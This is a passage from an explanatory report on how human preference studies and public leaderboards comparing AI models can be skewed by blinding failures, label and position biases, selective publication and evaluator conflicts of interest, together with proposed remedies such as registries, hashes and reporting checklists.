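In an earlier experiment with GPT-2, Köbis and Mossink used poems by 30 amateurs, who took about 11 minutes each. They drew the human poems at random from the acceptable entries but picked the AI's poems themselves from those with some poetic feature such as rhyme. Readers preferred the amateurs' poems 57% of the time. In the later experiment, readers preferred professional poets' poems to picked AI poems 62% of the time. That 5-point difference is about as large as the effect of picking, but the poets' skill may not explain all of it because the version of GPT-2 also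 changed between the experiments.

The ChatGPT-3.5 experiment used fairly short poems that were not extremely well known, which made readers less likely to recognise them. This choice also excluded many of the poems that made Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson famous, so a win for ChatGPT would not show that people prefer its poems to the poets' best work.

In a survey by Si and colleagues, 37 of the 49 experts said they had thought of their submitted idea during the study. On average, the experts ranked their submissions at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI's entries were the top-ranked of about 200 distinct ideas per topic. This comparison is a fair test of what experts and AI can produce on request, but it doesn't show that AI ideas are more novel than the ideas experts choose to pursue.

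The choice of which rival AI model to compare against often depends on whose outputs are available. Parti's developers reported that raters found its images more realistic than those of XMC-GAN, an older model, for 91.7% of prompts. They chose XMC-GAN because it had the best FID among public models with images available for the same prompts. Imagen, a newer model, had an FID of 7.27, almost identical to Parti's 7.23, but raters never compared the two. The 91.7% result shows a large improvement over an older model, but not whether people would prefer Parti to its closest competitor.

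Chakrabarty and colleagues chose stronger human writers for comparison, but these were trained writers imitating famous authors. Readers saw the famous authors' own passages only as a guide for judging style, so the votes don't show how the fine-tuned models would have done against those authors.

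## What does blinding prevent, and what does it leave open?

Blinding keeps people in the study from knowing which system produced which output. Without it, some raters would vote for the company they trust, even if A's developer draws the prompts at random and shows raters each model's first answer. The term usually refers to blinding raters, but other people can also bias the result.

| Person | What they could do if they knew which answers were A's |
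|---|---|
| Rater | Vote for or against a company, or AI in general |
| Staff who deal with raters | Answer raters' questions in a way that favours A |
| Whoever decides exclusions | Find reasons to drop raters who preferred B |
| Analyst | Try different analyses until A wins |

Renaming the models "system 1" and "system 2" stops an analyst from favouring the model they prefer, but they can still choose whichever analysis gives a significant difference. To prevent that, a colleague can give the analyst randomly shuffled votes to write the code with, and hand over the real votes once the code is final.

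### A blind comparison of A and B

The developer could add this entry to its registration:

> A script gives each answer a random code and removes any phrase that names a model or company. Raters see two complete answers at once, in the same font and layout, marked only "left" and "right". Two raters judge each prompt, one assigned at random to see A on the left and the other to see it on the right. Staff use prepared replies to raters' questions. A colleague with no other role holds the key to the codes, and releases it only after we have applied the exclusion rule and saved the final analysis code.

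"Left" and "right" are better labels than fixed names. The min-p researchers called their samplers Model A, B and C. This hid the samplers' identities, but a rater who enjoyed Model B's first story might have expected to like its next one.

Yang and colleagues did much of this in their study of image generators, hiding the models' identities and randomizing the left-right order for every vote. But they describe the votes they removed only as "incomplete or invalid", so a reader can't tell whether whoever removed them knew which model had won. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) were clearer about this step in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They reviewed submissions without knowing which experimental group each participant was in, and replaced ten people before analysing any outcomes.

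### What a label does to a vote

Researchers measure the effect of a label by showing people the same text under different labels. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They showed 556 people five of these pairs each and asked them to pick the passage that better matched the intended style. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

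| Labels on the passages | People who chose GPT-4's | AI judges that chose GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Correct labels lowered GPT-4's score among human judges by 7.5 points, enough to turn a small win into a result no different from a tie. By comparison, publishing only the best of ten 200-vote studies raises a developer's score by about 5.4 points. However, the labels named Queneau as well as GPT-4, so some of the drop may reflect respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin got similar results with neutral labels, but they tested those only on AI judges.

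Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, found the same pattern with answers to popular questions. People tended to prefer the AI's answers, but much less so when they knew the source.

The effect is less reliable than these two studies suggest. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran sixteen experiments in which people rated ChatGPT's creative writing, and told some of them that a person had written it. Disclosing the AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business, but the researchers' *Online Appendix* shows that results varied between experiments. In one with 2,755 people, the AI label reduced enjoyment (p = 0.029) but had no clear effect on ratings of quality (p = 0.91) or creativity (p = 0.41). In the next, with 2,753 people and stories from a newer version of ChatGPT, it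 lowered all three.

A preregistered experiment on short fiction, *Know Your Author* (2026), found no reliable effect of authorship labels on ratings. Stories averaged 4.72 when labelled as human, 4.52 when the same stories were labelled as AI, and 4.37 with no label. But with 254 readers split into three groups, the gap between the human and AI labels has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. A 6% penalty would be about 0.3 points, so this result doesn't contradict the sixteen experiments.

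Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people on how consumers respond to AI in areas from entertainment to finance. The overall effect was −0.21 standard deviations. If two groups' ratings differ by that much, a random rating from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 56% of the time. The accompanying results page, *Descriptive Statistics*, breaks the figure down:

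| Results included | Effect of AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| From 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 |
| From 2020 on | −0.12 |
| AI compared with a human expert | −0.27 |
| AI compared with a non-expert | 0.01 |
| Separate groups of people | −0.19 |
| The same people in both conditions | −0.38 |

The bias seems to be fading, and it may be mostly a preference for experts, which would fit the doubt about Queneau's name. The last row is the most worrying for preference studies, because their raters also see both systems, but it is based on only 47 of the 440 results. The results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to 0.78, so nobody can correct an unblinded study by subtracting a standard penalty.

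The size of the effect also depends on what people judge. In art, Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* found a small negative effect on how much people liked a work and a moderate one on how much meaning they saw in it. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that he found stronger bias in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. This matters because many preference studies recruit their raters online. For news, Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and found that an AI label slightly lowered credibility, with a larger drop when a human had written the article.

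In most of these experiments the choice was between AI and a human, whereas A's developer is comparing two AI models. A study by Morabito and colleagues is closer to that case. In it, 162 people each worked with one of six models after reading a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence 0.66 standard deviations higher than those who had read a deflated one, and its usefulness and ease of use 0.43 higher. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present. The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no clear effect on it.

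An experiment by Morabito and colleagues gives good reason to hide model names, but it provides little evidence about votes from people who never saw the names. Its participants thought they knew which model they were using and gave their general impression of it, while visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous answers. Morabito and colleagues therefore go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves.

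### Left and right

Raters can also favour an answer because of where it appears. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in its human preference data in favour of the response that raters saw later. It calls this small compared with the position biases of 25 to 75% found in AI judges in earlier work. But the difference is not so small when comparing leading models. If the later of two equally good answers gets 52.6% of the votes, a developer who always shows their own model's answer second gains about 18 rating points.

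Alternating the positions, as in the registration entry, cancels this advantage, but careless votes still pull the measured win rate toward 50%. If a tenth of votes go to the right-hand answer regardless of its content, half of those go to A, and a true win rate of 55% is measured as 54.5%.

To measure position bias directly, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) showed people 15 pairs and then the same pairs in reverse order. A's developer can simply check whether the right-hand answer won more than half the votes. A statistical correction can help with votes already collected in an unbalanced order. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) extended the Bradley–Terry model to account for position and similar distractions, and got more accurate rankings from real votes by online workers.

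### How raters see through a blind

An answer sometimes reveals which model wrote it by naming the model's maker. A script can catch most of these phrases. Raters who watch the answers appear can also recognize a model by its speed, so the developer should save all answers beforehand and show them complete.

Style is much harder to hide. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to identify which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It could even tell apart four sizes of the same model, Qwen 2.5, with 59.8% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed high when the chatbots were told to write to a given length and format.

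People are worse at recognising which model wrote a response. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles* reports that the researchers themselves got only 60 to 70% right with two models. But they were trying to recognise the models, as would an employee of A's developer who wanted to vote for A on a public site.

Arena's rankings count only votes cast while the models are anonymous. The site shows the names after each vote and then draws new models, even within the same chat, so a visitor can't keep voting for a model whose name has just appeared. The models' styles are still visible, and seeing the names probably helps regular visitors learn to recognise those styles.

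Hiding names also doesn't stop a judge from favouring a style for its own sake. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight AI models rank answers to 200 medical questions. The judges favoured their own model's answers by 1.24 on the study's scale when names were hidden and by about 1.15 when names were shown, so the bias evidently came from the answers themselves. People may behave differently, but a rater could consistently favour a system without guessing what it is.

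### Testing whether the blind held

The simplest test of blinding is for the developer to ask each rater, after their last vote, which answer in the last pair came from A, using A's real name. Asking earlier would make raters think about the source while they vote. With 120 raters, about 60 should be right by chance, and 72 or more would suggest that some recognised A.

A good result on this test is only mildly reassuring. If raters recognise the models in a fraction r of pairs and guess in the rest, they will be right in

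r + (1 − r) / 2 = (1 + r) / 2

of cases. If they recognise one pair in five, that comes to 60%, or 72 out of 120, so the test would miss the problem about half the time.

If raters guess the source more often than chance, that result is also ambiguous, because they may assume that the better answer came from the more famous model. If no rater recognises either model's writing, A wins 55% of the votes, and every rater guesses that A wrote the answer they preferred, then 55% of the guesses will be right even though the blind held. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), on AI-generated art, found that people's liking for a work and their belief about its source go together whichever question comes first. Researchers have to change one of them to find out which causes the other.

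A's developer could test whether names affect raters' choices by recruiting two extra groups, as Haverals and Martin did, and showing one the correct names and the other swapped names. If the win rate hardly differs between them, it doesn't matter much whether raters in the main study recognised A. If it does differ, the developer can estimate how much recognition shifted the main result. Accuracy of 60 to 70%, like the Carnegie Mellon researchers', means recognising 20 to 40% of pairs. If recognition had the same effect as Haverals and Martin's correct labels, it would shift the win rate by 1.5 to 3 points. This estimate is rough because ordinary raters are probably worse at recognising models, and two AI companies may not divide opinion as much as GPT-4 and Queneau.

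### Is style a distraction or part of the answer?

The registration entry specifies only a common font and layout, which has no downside. Converting every answer to plain text and cutting it to a standard length would make the blind stronger, but the study would then measure a product that nobody uses. Users get the original answers, with their headings, lists and extra paragraphs, and some of that formatting is useful to them, as when a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow. The study still wouldn't be fully blind, since *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* shows that models remain recognisable when their length and format are controlled.

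The alternative is to leave the answers alone and adjust the ratings. Arena calls this style control, and does it by adding features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model. A simple version for length would be:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + b·x) / 400))

Here x is how much longer A's answer is than B's, in hundreds of words, and b is the number of rating points each extra hundred words adds, estimated from the votes. The adjusted lead, d, is A's lead when both answers are equally long. Suppose A's answers are always 200 words longer than B's and A leads by 30 points overall. If votes on other pairs of models show that each extra hundred words adds 10 points, A's adjusted lead is 30 − (2 × 10) = 10 points.

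Whether 30 or 10 is the better figure depends on why raters like long answers. The adjustment removes a bias if raters skim and take length as a sign of effort, but it removes credit that A deserves if the extra words contain useful detail. The votes look the same in both cases. Correcting for position doesn't raise this problem, because the side an answer appears on has no bearing on its quality.

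The unadjusted figure is the safer primary outcome because it describes what people chose when they saw what users see. The adjusted figure is a useful secondary result, especially given how well the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick did on Arena with long answers full of emoticons. The developer should register which figure is primary before voting starts. Otherwise, it could wait for the votes and publish whichever lead is larger.

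### Blind votes in a selected study

Blinding does nothing about choices people make before or after the vote. Visitors to Chatbot Arena voted blind on Meta's private variants, and the min-p raters didn't know which sampler had produced which story.

Even if everyone listed in the first table is perfectly blind, the developer can still make travel plans, where A is strong, half of the prompts instead of the fifth they make up in real use. As in the earlier example, this raises A's expected win rate from 46% to 55%. The developer can then run the 200-vote study three times and publish only the best result, which should be about 58%. It can truthfully write that nobody knew which answers were A's, and raters' guesses would confirm this.

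## How can an outsider tell that nothing was left out?

Suppose A's developer runs a blinded, registered study ten times, with 200 votes each time, and cites only the best result. If A and B are equally good, that result should show A winning about 55.4% of the votes. The other nine registrations are private, so outsiders can't see them. An outsider can read the cited study's plan, confirm that the developer followed it and recount the votes, but will find no fault because that study has none.

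Companies rarely say whether they ran studies they didn't report. Carro and colleagues point out that recent system cards (the reports published alongside new models) from some of the largest AI developers contain very little about why the developer chose the benchmarks and human evaluations it reported, or whether it tested the model on others. An outsider needs evidence about the whole set of studies to detect the unreported ones.

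### A public list of every study

A complete list of drug trials can reveal which results are missing from medical journals. Drug companies have to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the trials they run to get a drug approved. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with the journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

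AI developers don't have to register their preference studies. A useful registry would list each study under its sponsor's name, with the exact models, the planned number of votes, the start date and eventually the result. Anyone who looked up A's developer would then see that it had registered ten studies and published one.

A registry proves that the listed studies exist, but not that the list is complete. The developer could leave nine studies out, register them under a contractor's name, or call them pilots. The registry could address the last problem by requiring an entry for any test in which people compare A with B, whatever the developer calls it.

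Medicine also needed enforcement. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that weren't registered at the start, and US law requires many trials to post their results within a year of finishing. But Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials covered by that law had met the deadline. A registry for preference studies would be harder to enforce, because a company can announce its win rates in a blog post without needing a journal.

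An auditor with access to a developer's account on a recruitment site such as Prolific could compare its payment records with the registry. A developer who recruited raters ten times would have ten sets of payments. This check wouldn't catch studies that used the developer's own staff as raters.

### What a hash proves

A developer can prove that its plan existed by a certain date, without revealing the plan, by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The developer might post the string on 1 March and later publish the plan with the results. Anyone can then run the function on the plan and check that the strings match. The file should contain a long random number, because otherwise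 a rival could guess the plan's wording and check each guess against the string.

A match proves that the plan existed on 1 March and hasn't changed since, but not that the developer wrote it before collecting the votes. To check that, an outsider would need the dates of the votes from a source other than the developer, such as the rater website.

A match also can't prove that there was only one plan. The developer could post ten hashes from ten accounts and reveal only the plan that gave a favorable result. It could even do this with a single study, by hashing three plans for the same votes, each with a different primary outcome (accuracy, tone or overall preference), and revealing the one with the best result.

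A shared public log would make omissions harder to hide. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so nobody can remove an entry without visibly breaking the chain. If developers sign their entries and have to reveal each plan by a fixed date, readers can count the plans that a developer never revealed. But as with a registry, a developer can still run a study without entering it in the log.

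### Releasing the votes

A full release of the data has one row per vote. Each row gives the prompt, both outputs, their positions, a code for the rater, the time and the choice. Excluded votes stay in the file, with the reason for each exclusion.

With such a file, an outsider can recalculate A's win rate under a different tie rule or with the excluded raters put back. Critics of the min-p paper found the omitted baseline this way. Some gaps are easy to spot by comparing the file with the plan. If the plan called for two votes on each of 600 prompts and the file has only 580 prompts, the developer needs to explain the missing 20.

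The developer could still delete unfavourable votes before posting the file and replace them with new ones. It can rule this out by publishing a hash of the raw file before anyone learns which answers came from A. After any later deletion, the file would no longer match the published hash, and earlier deletions couldn't favour A as long as the blinding worked.

Arena has published the code that calculates its ratings and a fraction of its data, and claims in its policy that this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Arena says in its *FAQ* that the shared voting data include prompts, outcomes and model pairings, but not full conversation logs, for "privacy and methodological reasons". Outsiders can therefore check the method, but can only roughly check a particular rating. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, while a rating based on a random tenth of those votes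 would have a standard error of about 20. Outsiders also can't tell from the data how many variants a developer tried, because Arena removes private tests from the records it releases.

None of this exposes the nine missing studies. The developer can release every vote from the tenth and answer every question about it honestly.

### Repeating the study

An outsider who doubts the 55.4% can run the comparison again with new prompts, outputs and raters. If the models are equally good, a repeat with 2,000 votes will probably give A between 48% and 52%. A result in that range would be strong evidence against the original figure, whether it came from hiding other studies, choosing prompts that favored A or inventing votes.

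A result of 55.4% would be much weaker evidence that the developer hid anything, because a single honest study of two equal models would still produce that or more about 6% of the time.

A series of repeats reveals more than a single one. Suppose an outsider repeats twelve of the developer's published comparisons. Without selection, A's score should be about as likely to rise as to fall each time, and the chance that it falls in ten or more of the twelve is about 2%. That many falls would point to selection, but the developer could just as easily have selected prompts or outputs as whole studies.

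The outsider has to repeat either all of the developer's published comparisons or a random sample of them. If they repeat only the most surprising results, most will come out smaller even if the developer was honest, because surprising results tend to depend more on luck. No one can repeat a comparison once the company withdraws the version of the model that raters judged.

### Statistical traces of missing studies

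Some statistical methods look for signs of missing results in the published ones. Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced the p-curve in 2014. It shows how the p-values of significant results, which are the most likely to be published, are spread between 0 and 0.05. If two models are equally good, every p-value in that range is equally likely, so a fifth of the significant wins should have a p-value below 0.01. If the winning model is really better, more than a fifth should.

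| A's true win rate | Votes per study | Share of significant wins with p below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any number | 20% |
| 53% | 200 | 32% |
| 53% | 2,000 | 71% |
| 55% | 1,050 | 83% |

The method holds up well when a developer runs several studies and publishes only the best one. If every published win were the best of ten studies of equally good models, the share would rise only from 20% to about 22%, so a long list of such wins would still look like chance.

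But the p-curve needs a long list of published wins. With only five published wins between equal models, there is about a 6% chance that three or more have p-values below 0.01. Distinguishing a true preference rate of 53% from one of 50% in studies of 200 votes would take dozens of published wins, and a developer who cites one study gives the outsider no curve to examine. The p-curve also tests whether at least some of the published studies reflect a real advantage, not whether any studies are missing. If A is better than B, the curve will still indicate a real advantage even if the developer hid every study that A lost.

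A funnel plot addresses missing studies more directly by plotting each study's result against its precision. The plot should look like a funnel, because small studies scatter widely on both sides of the true value and large ones sit close to it. If developers hide small studies that went badly, one side of the wide end is empty. Significant wins exaggerate A's lead most in small studies, so the published lead would shrink as the studies got larger.

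Small studies can also differ from large ones for honest reasons, such as using expert raters or prompts that separate the models better. Statisticians usually advise against testing a funnel plot for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies. The plot is also useless when all the studies are the same size, as they are in the example.

An outsider can also check whether the published studies succeed too often. If a developer publishes five studies, each with an even chance of detecting A's lead, all five should be significant only about 3% of the time. This calculation requires the size of A's true lead. If selection inflated the published lead, using it makes the studies look more powerful than they were, so the check misses many real cases. A critic who searches dozens of companies for a suspicious run will also eventually find one by chance.

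These methods suit a research field or a company with a long record of published comparisons, but they can reveal very little about a single product announcement.

### Evaluators who can publish a bad result

If an independent evaluator runs the study, the developer may be unable to hide it. Independent evaluation has political support in the United States, mostly for safety testing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators should issue their findings "whether favorable or unfavorable", document the basis for each finding and apply it only to the version they tested.

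It is still hard for an outsider to tell whether anything was left out. Kalkar and colleagues write that the leading developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like access, but Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already tensions over publishing the findings.

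New state laws will do little for preference studies. California's SB 813 sets up a process for recognising independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to use one. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, but these concern catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues themselves think a model may need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails, and preference studies usually test tasks closer to drafting emails.

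Standards for evaluators are also at an early stage. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a new network of independent evaluation organisations and a new standard for their work. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) was still inviting experts to advise on how much independence outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should have. A summary of a discussion among evaluators, published by the UK AI Security Institute, lists what evaluators should share as an open question. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is firmer and recommends maximum transparency by default. The minimum it proposes includes the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model's settings and the limits of the results. A developer could meet that minimum for one study without disclosing that it had run nine others.

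Publication rights matter more here than the evaluator's title. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) judges independence by whether participants can "publish, replicate and continue the evaluation". It applies its framework to Kenya's part in an international exercise on AI agents. Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the tests ran on the lead participant's platform, and there is no record that Kenya ran any itself. An evaluator in that position may be free to publish but unable to repeat a disputed test.

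A good contract would let the evaluator draw the prompts, collect the outputs through the same service that customers use, and publish on a fixed date. The developer could correct errors and remove trade secrets, but it couldn't cancel publication. The evaluator would also list every study the developer had commissioned, including any that it stopped early, so readers could spot repeated attempts with that evaluator. But a developer could also hire ten evaluators and cite only the best result, and readers would need a shared registry to spot that.

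Conferences have some leverage over academic papers. In its paper checklist, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tells authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs left out of the paper. If conferences asked a similar question about human studies, a team with unreported studies would have to disclose them or lie.

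Few people will lie on a form if somebody might check it. A conference could pick one in twenty accepted papers at random and ask their authors for the rater website's record of all their studies. A team that left studies out of each of ten accepted papers would have about a 40% chance of being audited at least once. These audits would cost little compared with repeating the studies, but they wouldn't cover companies that never submit papers.

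### Arena's income

An evaluator has its own reasons to favour one result over another, particularly if the companies it assesses also pay it. In September 2025, Arena began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualized revenue from this service (recent income projected over a full year) had reached $100 million by late June 2026, more than three times the December level. Arena's chief executive acknowledges that this income depends on usage and is not recurring. A dissatisfied customer can therefore presumably leave quickly. In October, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

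TechCrunch asked Arena's founders on a podcast whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. Arena decides how many private variants its system has room for, when to retire a model and how many fresh votes are "enough" to remove a preliminary label. These decisions can help or hurt a paying customer even if nobody alters a vote, and outsiders can't see how Arena makes them. Arena now also sells private testing, and requiring it to publish every private score, as Singh and colleagues demanded, would probably make that service less attractive to the companies that buy it.

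When Arena, then called LMArena, became a company, it wrote that staying neutral and earning people's trust would always be "essential to the success of our business". When it launched its paid service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method, with no preferential treatment, to keep the leaderboard free, and to offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions. It also promised paying customers representative samples of the votes so that they could check its work. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, tells users that their votes help to sustain "a free and independent platform", and presents the revenue as a sign that Arena has built a durable business around its mission.

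A leaderboard has some reason to protect its reputation, since its customers would soon find it worth little if people thought it was for sale. But this deters only practices that people can find out about. Visitors may notice if a poor model sits at the top, as they did with Llama 4 Maverick. They are much less likely to notice if one company is allowed to test thirty private variants and another only three.

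Arena could address much of the concern by publishing which ranked companies are its customers, how much of its revenue comes from the largest of them, and how many private tests each developer has run. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a template for reporting AI audits, notes that auditor independence is a persistent concern in AI, although researchers have long treated disclosing conflicts of interest as basic to academic integrity.

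Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Evaluators would then not depend on pleasing any one developer. The companies as a group could still prefer lenient evaluators, so someone else would have to choose which evaluators to fund.

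### Confidential testing and what to disclose

Developers have good reasons to keep some tests private. Most variants are unfinished, and publishing every score immediately could help rivals and discourage testing. Identifying a variant during the test would also mean that voters were no longer judging it blind. Arena argues that companies test many variations privately anyway, and that doing so on its site gives the public a say in which ones go forward.

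Publishing only the number of variants keeps nearly all of this information private but still helps readers judge the winner's score. The winner can't have been luckier than the luckiest variant in the group, so the number of variants and the votes per variant together limit the expected inflation of its score. For ten variants with 3,000 votes each, the limit is about 10 rating points. If the winner leads a rival by 12 points, a cautious reader should treat most of that lead as doubtful. If the variants differed a lot in quality, the true inflation would be smaller.

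The developer has to count every version that received votes, including versions with different instructions and versions tested outside Arena. Otherwise it could try nine variants on a private panel, submit the best one to Arena and truthfully report that Arena tested only one.

Delayed disclosure would give readers the scores as well. The developer could publish the results of all its private tests a year after releasing the model, under code names if necessary, when they would be of little use to rivals. To stop it from altering the list before then, it could publish a hash of the full list and the number of entries on launch day, or leave a copy with an outside auditor. Customers who chose a model in its first week would still have only the count. Because models are replaced every few months, many scores would also come out after people had stopped using the model.

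## What should authors and evaluators report about selection?

Readers need to know how many variants a developer tested, among other figures, but most published studies omit far more basic details. Mei and colleagues checked their 284 papers for 20 details that matter for repeating a human evaluation, such as the instructions to raters, the recruitment method and how disagreements were handled. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of these. The median paper reported 7, only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

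Of the papers, 98% named the qualities that raters judged, 85% gave the number of outputs, and 77% gave the number of raters. Only 9% included a statistical measure such as a standard error or confidence interval, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The coders gave credit for any information on an item, so these figures overstate how fully the papers reported each one.

Only 6% of the papers described steps to filter out unreliable data. Readers of the other 94% can't tell whether the researchers kept every vote or dropped some. Authors can remove this doubt with a sentence such as "We excluded no raters or votes."

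*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to collect similar details from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers in which people judged models' outputs gave consistently less detail than papers in which people built datasets. The language model matched the researchers' final answers about 80% of the time on a test set, so this broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage in the paper.

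### What the standard forms cover

Researchers who want to report more can fill in a standard form. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) is the most detailed one for human evaluations of language systems, at about 14 pages when blank. It has a question on how the authors selected the outputs, with options ranging from a random script to selection by hand. Authors also use the form to link to any pre-registration and describe their rules for excluding raters.

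The form has no question about how many outputs the authors discarded, which variants they tried or what other studies they ran. Under its instructions, authors leave excluded people out of the number of raters. In the earlier example, a developer who dropped two of 20 raters would enter 18, and readers would learn about the other two only if the developer mentioned them in a free-text box.

Authors who submit to the main language-research conferences must complete ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. Its section on computational experiments covers variants quite well. Authors should report their search for good settings, including runs that didn't give the best result, and say whether a figure is a maximum, an average or a single run. But the five questions on human raters cover only instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethical approval and demographics, so authors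 don't have to report how many raters they excluded.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared reporting before and after the checklist was introduced in 2022 and found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Reporting was already getting better, perhaps partly because another large conference had introduced a similar checklist a year earlier. Mei and colleagues note that authors fill in such checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely audit the answers. Readers can now do some of that checking because the conferences have begun publishing completed checklists alongside papers, as announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

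Medicine has a stricter reporting standard. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items for reports of randomised trials. Authors who follow it give the trial's registration number, explain important changes to the plan, report every primary and secondary outcome, and separate planned analyses from later ones. They also explain any early looks at the data and why the trial stopped.

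| Form | Discarded outputs | Variants tried | Excluded raters or patients | Unpublished studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDS 3.0 | How authors selected outputs, but not how many they discarded | No | Rules, but not numbers | No |
| ACL checklist | No | Yes, for computational experiments | No | No |
| CONSORT 2025 | Not relevant to most trials | No | Numbers and reasons | No |
| Mei and colleagues' 20 criteria | No | No | Any filtering steps | No |

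None of the four covers unpublished studies. CONSORT comes closest, because its checklist includes the trial's registration number, which readers can use to find the registry and look for the sponsor's other trials.

Some evidence suggests that CONSORT helps. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials that found more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items in journals that endorsed CONSORT. They add that this doesn't prove CONSORT caused the difference, since better journals may be more likely to endorse it. Goldacre and colleagues also showed that journals can endorse CONSORT without enforcing it, as they found undeclared changes in most of the trials they checked.

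Another problem, according to Carro and colleagues, is that forms evaluators complete after the evaluation can "just wash questionable practices". A developer could select the best of five answers, describe the raters' training in detail and still produce an impressive datasheet.

### A flow diagram for votes

The most useful part of CONSORT for preference studies is its flow diagram, which tracks patients from enrolment to analysis. Authors report how many people they assigned to each treatment, how many they analysed, and the reason for every loss in between. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* points out that people excluded after assignment are unlikely to be representative of the rest.

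The reported numbers also have to add up, so readers can work out by subtraction how many people are missing. The same check would have caught the misreported number of test items that Thomson and colleagues found in one paper.

Suppose the developer of model A has now finished its registered study of 1,200 votes. Its flow table could look like this:

| | At the start | Removed | Reason | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
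| Variants of A | 10 | 9 | Lower scores in the pilot | 1 |
| Prompts | 618 | 18 | Personal data | 600 |
| Answers from each model | 600 | 0 | None | 600 |
| Raters | 131 | 11 | Failed a registered check | 120 |
| Votes | 1,310 | 110 | Came from those 11 raters | 1,200 |

A medical flow diagram starts when patients enrol, so copying it directly would leave out the first row, which can matter more than all the others in a preference study.

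### What to disclose at each point

For each of the eight selection points from the first section, readers need to know how many candidates there were, how many the study kept, who chose them, by what rule, and whether that person had already seen any results, including outputs as well as votes. How much the other details matter often depends on this last one, as with the analyst in the first section who dropped forty trivial prompts after seeing the votes.

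| Selection point | Numbers to report | What to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outputs | Answers generated and shown per prompt, for each system | Who or what picked them, and any retries |
| 2. Prompts | Prompts available, drawn and removed | Their source, and whether anyone had seen the answers |
| 3. Rivals and settings | Rivals tried, and settings tried for each system | Why the study used these |
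| 4. Variants | Every version tested, with the votes for each | Whether the votes used to choose the winner count in its score |
| 5. Raters and exclusions | Raters recruited and excluded, and votes removed | The exclusion rule, and the result with everyone included |
| 6. Outcome measures | Questions put to raters, and tests run | Which outcome was primary, and when the authors decided this |
| 7. Stopping time | Votes planned and collected, and looks at the results | Why voting stopped |
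| 8. Whole studies | All studies of the same systems, including pilots and abandoned ones | The result of each, or why it has none |

No list of analyses can include the ones a developer would have run if the votes had come out differently. Authors should date their choices, or link to the registered plan, so readers can see which choices came before the votes.

### Two model disclosures

A disclosure that covers all eight points can still be short. A's developer could write:

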